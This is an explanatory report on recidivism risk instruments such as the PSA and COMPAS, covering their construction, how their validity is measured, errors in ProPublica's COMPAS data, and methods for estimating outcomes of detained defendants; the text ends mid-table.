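# Recidivism prediction instruments at pretrial and sentencing: testing their validity and their effects on different groups

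## What the instruments predict and how courts use them

A risk instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, into a score for the chance of a future event. In criminal courts the event is usually failure to appear (missing a required court date while released before trial) or rearrest (a new arrest recorded within a set period). Probation and parole departments in the United States were the first to use such scores, to plan supervision and treatment, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a leading American ruling on the subject. Courts have since begun to consider the scores when deciding bail and sentences.

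The American Bar Association urged states to adopt the instruments, partly out of concern that locking up low-risk people with high-risk ones can make the low-risk people more likely to reoffend. But Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned in 2014 that the scores might worsen "unwarranted and unjust disparities" (quoted in *State v. Loomis*, a 2017 Harvard Law Review case note). Evidence can settle much of this disagreement, but interpreting it requires knowing what a given score predicts and what the judge has to decide.

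### The two decisions

The law presumes a defendant innocent before trial, and the few lawful questions for a judge deciding on release are whether the defendant will return to court and whether anyone will be in danger in the meantime. As the U.S. Department of Justice's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* explains, a federal judge must release the defendant on a promise to appear or an unsecured bond unless that would fail to "reasonably assure" appearance or would endanger someone. To order detention under the U.S. Code's *18 USC 3142*, the judge must find after a hearing that no condition or combination of conditions would reasonably assure both appearance and safety. State rules differ in detail.

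Scores for failure to appear and for rearrest match these questions fairly well, though not completely. Rearrest includes arrests for offenses such as shoplifting, which few people would call a danger to the community. The advocacy group Upturn identified another gap in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*. The law requires courts to consider how much risk would remain after they imposed supervision or arranged support, but the instruments do not account for the effects of such conditions. A high score alone therefore cannot determine whether someone should be detained.

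A court has more to weigh at sentencing than before trial. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed four purposes of a sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation (using prison to keep a dangerous person away from others). A forecast of rearrest is relevant to segregation and, alongside an assessment of treatment needs, to rehabilitation. It does not help a judge decide what punishment a person deserves. The Wisconsin court therefore called risk scores "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence.

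The case shows how easily a court can mix the purposes. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report, the background file a judge reads before sentencing, included scores from COMPAS, a commercial instrument, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether a person goes to prison. The trial judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation.

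The higher court upheld the sentence because other factors independently supported it, but it limited how judges may use COMPAS scores in future cases. Judges may use a score to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether supervision in the community would be safe, and to set the terms of that supervision, but not to decide whether someone is incarcerated or how severe the sentence should be. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because diverting a low-risk person from prison is itself a decision about incarceration. Someone denied diversion because of a high score goes to prison partly because of that score.

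### How a score is made

Developers begin with old cases whose outcomes they know. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial instrument completed in 2013 and funded by the philanthropy now named Arnold Ventures, is a well-documented example. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the researchers assembled nine datasets from seven states, the federal courts and the District of Columbia, with a total of 1,515,051 cases. They kept the 746,525 cases in which the defendant was released at some point before trial, since a person in jail has little opportunity to miss court or be arrested in the community. They then searched 960 candidate factors in the data for those that best predicted the outcomes across jurisdictions.

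A regression then gives each factor a weight. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the usual choice is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

In this equation, p is the chance of the outcome, and each x records a fact about the person, such as 1 if another charge is pending and 0 if not. Fitting the model finds the values of a and b that best match the past cases. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio, the number by which the odds multiply when the fact is present and all else is equal. If the odds of rearrest are 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) without a pending charge, and a pending charge has an odds ratio of 2, the odds with one are 2 to 4 (a 33% chance).

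Developers turn the weights into whole points so that courts don't have to work with logarithms. Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's two creators, told Stanford Law School (2019) that the team based the points on rounded odds ratios to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in more places. Rounding loses some precision, and the regression adds the logarithms of the odds ratios rather than the ratios themselves, so a sum of points only approximates the fitted model. Finally, the developers group the point totals into a few bands and report how often people in each band had the outcome.

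### The Public Safety Assessment

The PSA uses nine factors, all of which an assessor can find in court and police records without an interview. The developers tested factors that need an interview and found that they did not improve prediction. *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) limits the criminal history to adult records. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the scoring rules published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, gives the points for each outcome. Two of the nine factors have a variant, so the table has eleven rows above the row for the maximum.

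| Factor | Failure to appear | Rearrest | Violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at current arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
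| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Failures to appear in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The totals for failure to appear and for rearrest each convert to a scale from 1 to 6. The next table shows the conversion and the outcome rates in the development data, which Stanford Law School reproduced.

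| Scaled score | Failure-to-appear points | Share who failed to appear | Rearrest points | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 1–2 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 3–4 | 23% |
| 4 | 3–4 | 31% | 5–6 | 30% |
| 5 | 5–6 | 35% | 7–8 | 48% |
| 6 | 7 | 40% | 9–13 | 55% |

Suppose a 21-year-old is arrested for shoplifting with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, one missed court date last year and no past sentence of incarceration. For failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed court date 2, for a total of 4 and a scaled score of 4. For rearrest, age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, and the conviction and missed court date 1 each, for a total of 7 and a scaled score of 5. In the development data, 48% of people with that rearrest score had a new arrest. If the same person were 23, the two points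 for age would disappear, the scaled score would fall to 4, and the matching rate would be 30%. The jump comes from the age cut-off and the edges of the score bands, since no birthday changes a person that much.

The same score also corresponds to different rates on the two scales. Of the people who scored 5 for failure to appear, 35% missed court, while 48% of those who scored 5 for rearrest were rearrested. Most people with the worst possible score for failure to appear did come to court.

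For violence, the instrument also converts points to a score from 1 to 6, but the judge sees only a flag, which appears at 4 points or more. On the scale as first developed, 3.9% of people with a score of 3 had a new arrest for violence, against 4.3% of those with a 4, 6.1% with a 5 and 11.1% with a 6. The measured risk therefore hardly changes at the point where the flag begins. Even at the top score, about 89 people in 100 had no such arrest, so the flag does not mean that a person will probably be violent.

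Each jurisdiction writes its own table matching combinations of scores with conditions of release, because the scores themselves are not recommendations. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this table a Release Conditions Matrix. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used in Dane County, Wisconsin, under the older name Decision Making Framework. It combined the scores with state law, local policy and available resources to produce a non-binding recommendation on bail and supervision. The court official then chose between a signature bond, which costs nothing up front, and cash bail.

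Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits users from altering the factors or points and requires them to report the three results separately. The matrix, however, is local policy, so two counties can give the same person identical scores and recommend different things. A test of the PSA in one county therefore tests the scores and the matrix together unless the researcher separates them.

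### COMPAS and the other tools

Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. It is a suite of scales for planning supervision and treatment as well as predicting recidivism. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made COMPAS famous, counted 137 questions on matters such as a parent's imprisonment or fights at school. Some are answered from records and others by the defendant, and each risk score uses only some of the answers. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives 25 items for the general recidivism scale and 28 for the violent recidivism scale, and describes both scales as linear equations.

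The output is a decile from 1 to 10, which ranks a person within a comparison group that Northpointe calls a norm group. Deciles 1–4 count as low, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high. A person in decile 4 looks riskier than about 30% of the norm group and less risky than about 60%. The decile does not give the probability of rearrest, and according to the guide, a low decile need not mean a low risk if the norm group happens to be violent. The agency can choose among eight norm groups, four for men and four for women, so the same answers can yield different deciles in different places.

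How much of the formula is secret depends on the scale and on who is asking. In the Loomis case, the company claimed that the weighting of the factors was a trade secret, so neither the court nor the defendant saw it. Stanford Law School (2019) obtained the eight factors in one version of the pretrial scale but not their weights, which Equivant gives to licensed users. The developers fitted that scale to data on 2,831 people charged with felonies in one Michigan county. The scale combines failure to appear and new felony arrests into one outcome, whereas the PSA separates them.

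The *Stanford Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Factsheet Project* lists other common pretrial tools, including the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, the Ohio Risk Assessment Tool and the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, introduced in the 1990s, is among the most widely used tools in the world for sentencing and probation.

Most of these instruments add up weighted facts and could run on paper, so it is misleading to call them all artificial intelligence, as public debate tends to do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that most deployed instruments appear to use classical statistics. They could identify only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board, whose system uses a random forest, a method that pools the predictions of many decision trees. The reason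 may be that the inputs are few (age, criminal record and pending charges), and studies disagree on whether more elaborate models predict crime any better from them.

Nobody keeps a complete register of where these instruments are used. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that adopted the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere, with entries as late as 2026. The list has no end dates, so it may include places that have since stopped using it. An undated survey, Movement Alliance Project's *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, found 11 states using the PSA, COMPAS or the Virginia or Ohio tools statewide, 178 further counties using one of these tools, and more than 50 counties with tools of their own. Of 267 jurisdictions that the project classified, 68% used a tool that combines failure to appear and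 rearrest in a single score.

The use of these tools at sentencing is harder to count. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a federal chart of tools by state, has columns for pretrial, jail, prison, release, parole and probation, but none for sentencing. By 2017, however, some states required the tools in sentencing proceedings.

### Reading a score against what happened

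Researchers judge each of these instruments by comparing its scores with outcomes. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people, and police rearrest 300 of them within the follow-up period. The instrument had labelled 400 people high risk, and police rearrested 200 of them but not the other 200. Of the 600 people it had not labelled high risk, police rearrested 100 and did not rearrest 500.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
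|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Not labelled high risk | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, here 300 out of 1,000 people, or 30%. The threshold is the lowest score that counts as high risk. In this example, 400 people score at or above it.

Positive predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who had the outcome, which is 200 out of 400, or 50%. The two error rates group people by outcome instead of by label. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were labelled high risk, which is 200 out of 700, or 28.6%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who were not labelled high risk, which is 100 out of 300, or 33.3%.

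These figures are easy to confuse because two of them are calculated from the same 200 people, who were labelled high risk but not rearrested. They are half of everyone labelled high risk and 28.6% of everyone who was not rearrested. A judge looking at a high score wants the first figure, while the second matters more to a defendant who would not have been rearrested.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is a limited measure of how useful an instrument is. The instrument labels 200 + 500 = 700 people correctly, or 70%. A useless rule that labelled nobody high risk would also be correct for 700 people.

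Moving the threshold changes all of these figures except the base rate, even though the instrument and the people stay the same. If a higher threshold labels only 200 people high risk, and police rearrest 120 of them, the positive predictive value rises to 60% and the false positive rate falls to 11.4% (80 out of 700), but the false negative rate rises to 60% (180 out of 300). Choosing a threshold means deciding how many needless high-risk labels the court will accept in order to miss fewer of the people whom police later rearrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this is a normative choice, which cannot be derived from the data.

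## Choosing the outcome, the follow-up period and the records

To count an instrument's errors, researchers must first decide which people had the outcome. They have to choose which event counts, how long to watch for it, how to treat time in custody and whose records to search. Each choice affects the base rate, and a mistake in one of them went unnoticed for three years in the field's best-known dataset.

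### Which event counts

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical agency, tracked a sample of 92,100 people to represent the 408,300 who left state prisons in 34 states in 2012. *Recidivism of State Prisoners Released in 2008 and 2012* (Durose, 2022) gives the results after five years.

| Outcome within five years of release | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Any arrest | 71% |
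| Arrest that led to a conviction | 54% |
| Return to prison | 46% |
| Arrest for a violent offense | 28% |

For the same people over the same five years, the base rate for any arrest is two and a half times the rate for violent arrest. Both rates would be too high as estimates for most pretrial defendants, because 43% of this group had at least ten earlier arrests.

An arrest requires less proof than a conviction, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing wrong. Counting only convictions removes many of those cases, but it makes the measure depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts too, and a conviction may come long after the arrest. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism Patterns Explorer* deals with the delay by counting any arrest within the follow-up period that led to a conviction. Return to prison is an imprecise measure of new crime because it includes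 people sent back for breaking the rules of parole or probation.

A new charge comes after an arrest and before a conviction. In its own 2009 study of COMPAS, Northpointe defined recidivism as an arrest with fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. ProPublica, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, interpreted this definition as a new criminal offense that led to a jail booking. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing court and charges for crimes that predated the score. Without the last two exclusions, any test of this kind would count a missed court date or an old crime as a new offense.

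The choice of outcome can also change the apparent trend. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, the five-year rearrest rate fell by six percentage points between people released in 2005 and those released in 2012, while the return-to-prison rate fell by 11 points and the rate of violent rearrest barely changed. All these measures depend, to differing degrees, on police practices.

People often describe failure to appear as "flight risk", although it covers every missed court date (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, *It's COMPASlicated*, 2021). According to surveys, people miss court because of work, scheduling and transport. A yes-or-no outcome puts someone who missed one hearing and attended nine in the same category as someone who left the state. An evaluator should separate these cases if the records allow it, because a text message may be enough to bring the first person to court.

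### How long to watch

In the group released in 2012, 37% were arrested within one year and 71% within five. For an earlier group, released in 24 states in 2008, the Bureau of Justice Statistics reported 43% within one year, 66% within three and 82% within ten. A rearrest rate is therefore of little use unless the follow-up period is stated.

A fixed window, such as two years from release, follows everyone for the same length of time and makes studies easier to compare. But a judge setting bail is concerned with the time before the case ends. Bao and colleagues note that developers intend pretrial instruments to be valid only for that period, which lasts two years at most. A two-year window will usually include arrests after the case has closed, as it does in ProPublica's data.

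Following each person until the case ends fits the judge's question better, but it gives the outcome more time to occur for some people than for others. If the chance of rearrest is 2% a month, someone whose case lasts two months has about a 4% chance of being rearrested before it ends, and someone whose case lasts a year has about a 22% chance. A court that cleared its cases faster would record fewer rearrests even if nobody's conduct changed.

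Survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event, can handle unequal periods. The common Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of people still without the outcome at time t as

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of people still under observation and without the outcome just before each point in time, and d is the number who have the outcome at that point. Suppose police arrest 10 of 100 released people in the first half-year. The records of 30 others then end, and police arrest 6 of the remaining 60 in the second half-year. The estimated share not rearrested within one year is 90/100 × 54/60 = 0.81, so the estimated one-year rearrest rate is 19%.

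Counting the 30 people as successes would give 16 out of 100, or 16%. Dropping them would give 16 out of 70, or 23%, because this removes people with short records and no arrest but keeps everyone arrested early. The Kaplan–Meier figure is right only if those 30 people faced the same risk as the 60 who remained. That assumption is doubtful when observation stops at the end of the case, since riskier people's cases may last longer.

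### Time in custody

A person who is scored on 1 January and stays in jail until the end of August is free for only four months of a one-year follow-up period. If the jail time counts as follow-up, that person can be recorded as not reoffending after a third of the time free that others had.

The usual remedy is to count only time outside custody and follow each person until they have spent a full year outside. ProPublica used a two-year version, keeping people without a new arrest only if it could observe them for two years outside jail and prison. The method needs longer records, and it treats time outside after months in jail as equivalent to time outside straight after an arrest. It cannot help with people the court never released, because they have no time outside to count.

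When the follow-up period starts matters even more at sentencing. Someone who begins a three-year prison term cannot be arrested in the community during the following two years, so follow-up has to start at release for that person, while for someone on probation it can start immediately.

### Linking the records

Records of scores, court cases, jail stays and prison terms are usually stored in separate systems with different identifiers, and staff often enter them by hand. The evaluator has to decide which records belong to the same person. A missed match hides a rearrest, and a false match attributes one person's arrest to someone else.

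ProPublica matched people by first name, last name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, it found errors in 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 points, which would amount to about 440 of the 11,757 pretrial defendants in its data. To link each score to a case, it accepted any case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment.

Its criminal records came from the clerk of Broward County, Florida, so it could have missed new arrests elsewhere. State agencies can similarly miss arrests in other states. *Recidivism After Release from Prison*, by the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, counts only arrests in Wisconsin. According to Durose, about one in ten of the people released in 2012 had an arrest in another state within five years. Leaving out those arrests would lower the rearrest rate by less than ten percentage points, because some of these people were also arrested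 in the state that released them.

A single state's records miss a larger share of arrests as the follow-up period lengthens. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *5 out of 6 State Prisoners Were Arrested Within 9 Years*, 8% of people arrested in the first year after release had an arrest in another state, compared with 14% of those arrested in the ninth year. National criminal history records can supply many of the missing arrests. Other outcomes are harder to follow. In one study of 30 states, the Bureau could measure return to prison in only 23.

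### The error in the ProPublica data

ProPublica published its data along with its 2016 investigation, and researchers have reused the files since. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which people received their scores and found a serious mistake in the two-year files.

The scores dated from January 2013 to December 2014, and the criminal records ended on 1 April 2016. Nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of records, so ProPublica should have left all of these people out of its two-year files. Its rule was to keep anyone with two years of observation or a rearrest within two years, so it removed those who had no new arrest but kept those who did. This is the same mistake as dropping the 30 people in the survival example.

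Because of the rule, the data included 998 extra people, all of whom had been rearrested. Barenstein removed them and recalculated the results using ProPublica's threshold, which counts a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrested within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Not rearrested within two years | 3,963 | 3,963 |
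| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| Share of low scorers not rearrested | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The correction removed only rearrested people, so it could not change the false positive rate. The false negative rate barely changed because 62% of the people removed had scored 5 or more, close to the 63% among the rearrested people who remained.

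Correcting the data therefore affects some published findings more than others. ProPublica wrote that the score correctly predicted recidivism 61% of the time, but the corrected figure is 52%. Northpointe's reply used the same faulty data and focused on the share of labels that proved wrong. With the corrected data, that share rises from 39% to 48% for high-risk labels and falls from 31% to 24% for low-risk labels. The difference in error rates between Black and white defendants, the finding that made the investigation famous, remains after the correction.

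| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

A simple check of rearrest rates by scoring date would have exposed the problem. In ProPublica's file, the two-year rate is between 35% and 38% for people scored in each quarter up to March 2014, then jumps to 99% or 100% for those scored later. Barenstein also ran a survival analysis on the larger set of 10,331 people from which ProPublica drew the file, and estimated a two-year rate of 34%, close to the corrected figure.

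The correction leaves a smaller imbalance. People who spent time in custody and had no new arrest were more likely to be excluded because they had not had two years out of custody, especially if they were scored shortly before the cutoff. This has little effect on the recidivism rate, which changes only from 36.2% to 36.3% when the cutoff is moved back to 15 January 2014. Other faults remain in the files. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the date of the score, and one of its files on violent recidivism omits everyone rearrested for a non-violent offense, although they should be counted as not having violently reoffended.

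### Reusing the data as a benchmark

Much of the reuse has little to do with courts. Computer scientists who design methods for making predictions fairer need a shared dataset on which to compare them, and ProPublica's is free, well known and about real people. Bao and colleagues advised against using it as a benchmark. They listed among its faults the unequal follow-up, the arrests after cases closed, the arbitrary threshold and a restricted range of scores. A method that looks fairer on such data may only be reproducing errors in the recorded outcome more closely.

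Bao and colleagues also objected that researchers ignored the data's context. Some manuscripts treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable result for the defendant simply because the dataset codes it as "positive". They recommended working with people who know how the courts produced the data, and using well-designed simulations when the aim is only to show that a method works, but they did not ask researchers to abandon criminal justice data.

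Practice has changed less than critics of the COMPAS data hoped. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) found that COMPAS data accounted for 69 of 280 dataset uses (24.6%) in fairness papers up to mid-2021, and for 8 uses (12.5%) in papers from two conferences in 2023. These shares are not directly comparable, because the two samples cover different conferences and kinds of work. The share for the most popular dataset, on census incomes, also fell, from 30.0% to 20.3%, while a new census collection accounted for 15.6%. Competition from other datasets may therefore explain the decline in COMPAS use just as well as the criticism does.

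*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism and keeps the COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with an earlier method. But six years after Barenstein's correction, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) says that its benchmark datasets, which include COMPAS, "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the two-year file in which Barenstein found the error.

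Studies that use the COMPAS dataset do not all analyze the same people. Simson and colleagues found eight ways of handling race among the 59 papers that gave enough detail. Of these papers, 38 discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups and one kept the data as they were. Simson and colleagues also tested the different ways researchers had processed another dataset, about bank customers. The ranking of models by fairness under one variation was almost unrelated to the ranking under another (an average correlation of 0.04).

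The number of people in a study is a quick clue to which version of the data it used. A total of 7,214 means that the data still include the 998 extra people, and *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) lists the dataset at that size. ProPublica's smaller sample of 6,172 has a rearrest rate of 45.5%, which suggests the same fault. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses 5,050 defendants, and readers need the processing code to know who is missing from a total like that.

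## Estimating outcomes for people who were never released

Nobody can observe what defendants detained until trial would have done if released. The data therefore contain outcomes only for people who were released, a gap researchers call selective labels. Judges detain some defendants because they consider them risky, but others stay in jail because they cannot raise the money for a bond, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out.

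Many studies leave out people who were detained. The developers of the PSA did so, and *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tests its method on 47,141 defendants who were all released before trial. The outcomes in these studies are observed, not estimated, but a court has to score everyone who comes before it, including the people it will detain.

### How the gap distorts a test

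Suppose 200 defendants come to court, half with a low risk score for failure to appear and half with a high one. The judge releases everyone with a low score. Among the high scorers, the judge releases only those with a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back. The data do not record whether a defendant had such a relative.

| | Low score | High score, relative present | High score, no relative |
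|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Judge's decision | Release | Release | Detain |
| Would miss court if released | 20 | 10 | 36 |

Released high scorers miss court 25% of the time. Detained high scorers with the same scores would have missed it 60% of the time. An evaluator who looks only at released people, or who counts detained people as having appeared, gets the wrong figures for the instrument.

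| | If everyone were released | Released people only | Detained people counted as appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| Positive predictive value | 46% | 25% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% | 53% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 67% | 67% |

High scorers are actually more than twice as likely as low scorers to miss court (46% against 20%). Among released people, the difference nearly disappears, and in the last column high scorers appear less likely to miss court than low scorers.

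The distortion depends on why judges depart from the recorded facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish unrecorded facts that may predict the outcome, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's fatigue. If only noise separated released from detained people with the same score, the two groups would be alike on average, and outcomes among the released would be a fair estimate for the detained. Researchers cannot check this from the released people's outcomes alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that researchers conducting validation studies often give too little attention to how the outcomes came to be observed.

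Selective release can distort comparisons between groups in the same way. If a second group of 200 defendants had exactly the same scores and conduct, but the judge released all of its high scorers, the evaluator would observe a positive predictive value of 25% in the first group and 46% in the second, and false positive rates of 27% and 40%. The instrument would appear to treat the groups differently, although the difference would come entirely from the judge's decisions. Selection can also hide a real difference, so equal rates among released people do not prove that the instrument treats the groups equally.

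### Giving detained people the released rate

The simplest way to estimate the missing outcomes is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. In the example, this gives an estimated rate of 25% for the 60 detained high scorers, which is 35 percentage points below the true rate. The assumption holds only if the data record every reason for detention that also predicts the outcome.

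*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compared three of the several versions of this repair with two cruder rules, using 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, typically after an escape or a death. Steging and Zbiegień also treated the outcome as unknown when a defendant had not paid the bail in full, since these defendants usually stayed in jail too.

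| Treatment of cases with an unknown outcome | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | Detained people would have come to court if released |
| Count detention as a failure to appear | Detained people would have missed court if released |
| Drop the cases | Detained people are a random sample of all defendants |
| Drop the cases and reweight the rest | The data record every factor behind release, and everyone had some chance of it |
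| Copy the outcome of the most similar released people | The measure of similarity captures what matters |

Reweighting uses released people to represent detained people with similar recorded characteristics. A released person who had a 25% chance of release, based on those characteristics, counts as four people, and one who had an 80% chance counts as 1.25.

The choice of method for handling detained people's unknown outcomes sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of statistical model did. On cases with known outcomes, every combination of method and model performed about equally badly, scoring between 9.8 and 11.5 on a correlation scale from −100 to 100. Testing on released people therefore could not show which method was right for detained people.

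### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Better evidence comes from courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random. If two judges receive similar defendants and one releases more of them, that judge's records include outcomes for the kind of defendant the other judge detained.

Suppose each judge hears 100 cases. The strict judge releases 80 people, of whom 14 miss court, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. If the strict judge's 20 detained defendants would have missed court at the same 17.5% rate as those released, then 17.5 people would be expected to miss court if all 100 were released. But 18 of the lenient judge's defendants missed court even though ten were detained. In samples large enough to rule out chance, this kind of conflict shows that the released rate is too low for the detained defendants.

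The same records can test an algorithm. An evaluator takes the 90 people whom the lenient judge released, has the algorithm "detain" the ten with the highest predicted risk, and counts the missed court dates among the rest. If six of those ten missed court, the algorithm releases 80 people with 12 missed court dates, compared with 14 for the strict judge. The comparison uses only observed outcomes. This method, called contraction, requires random assignment of defendants to judges and a lenient judge who releases a large share of them. It can only test a policy of detaining more people than the lenient judge did, because there are no outcomes for anyone that judge kept in jail.

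*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to New York City, using data on arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that the city made 1,460,462 arrests in that time, and that 758,027 cases remained after the removal of duplicates and of cases that never reached a release decision, such as those that ended at the first hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside 203,338 cases for a final test and trained gradient boosted trees on the released defendants in the rest. This method builds decision trees in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm used the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race. It predicted failure to appear, the only risk that New York law then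 allowed judges to consider.

The judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The extra people whom stricter judges detained came from the whole range of predicted risk, not only the top, so following the algorithm's ranking could have achieved the same reduction in missed court dates with fewer detentions.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm replaced the judges. It ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released those with the lowest risk first. With the same share of defendants detained, crime, which in these figures means failure to appear, fell by up to 24.7%. With crime held constant, detention fell by up to 41.9%, which would take the share of defendants in jail from about 26% to about 15%. A city could not have both reductions in full, because they are two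 uses of the same improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues also reported that an algorithm could achieve gains of this kind while reducing racial disparities in detention.

Both results require the algorithm to release some people whom judges had detained, and contraction cannot show what those people would have done. The simulation assigned them the outcome rate of released people with similar records. This assumes that the two groups are equally risky, which is the assumption that random assignment was meant to avoid. When Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation assuming that detained people were riskier than released people with similar records, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

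Even if the missing outcomes were estimated perfectly, these gains would not be a forecast of what the algorithm would achieve in practice. The simulation gives the algorithm the final decision, while a real judge sees a score and may ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that real instruments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and the randomized trial in Dane County directly tested what changes when judges are given a score. The simulation also treats every missed court date as equally bad. A judge who releases a risky defendant with small children may be weighing the harm of detention rather than misjudging the risk.

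### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

With many judges instead of two, an evaluator can plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court. In the example, the strict judge released 80% of defendants, and 17.5% of those released missed court. For the lenient judge, the figures are 90% and 20%. A straight line through these two points reaches 22.5% at a release rate of 100%, so an estimated 22.5% of defendants would miss court if a judge released everyone. If that estimate is right, 8.5 of the strict judge's 20 detained defendants, or 42.5%, would have missed court.

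Arnold, Dobbie and Hull developed the approach in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022) to study judges. They attributed two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to disparate impact, meaning differences in treatment between people with the same potential for misconduct (failure to appear or rearrest). In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), they extended the method to an algorithm's recommendations, using 595,186 cases and 268 judges. They trained an algorithm much like the one in the 2018 simulation, without race, ethnicity or gender as inputs, and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the actual release rate.

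They then asked whether the algorithm recommended release equally often for white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Nobody knows which detained individuals belong in which category, but the comparison needs only averages. For each race, let μ be the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Let ρ be the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release, and let r be the share of all defendants whom the algorithm would release. Then

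release rate among people who would commit misconduct = ρ / μ

release rate among people who would not = (r − ρ) / (1 − μ)

The evaluator can count r directly, and extrapolation across judges supplies μ and ρ. With two races, that makes four quantities to estimate.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| ρ | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| ρ / μ | 65% | 49% |

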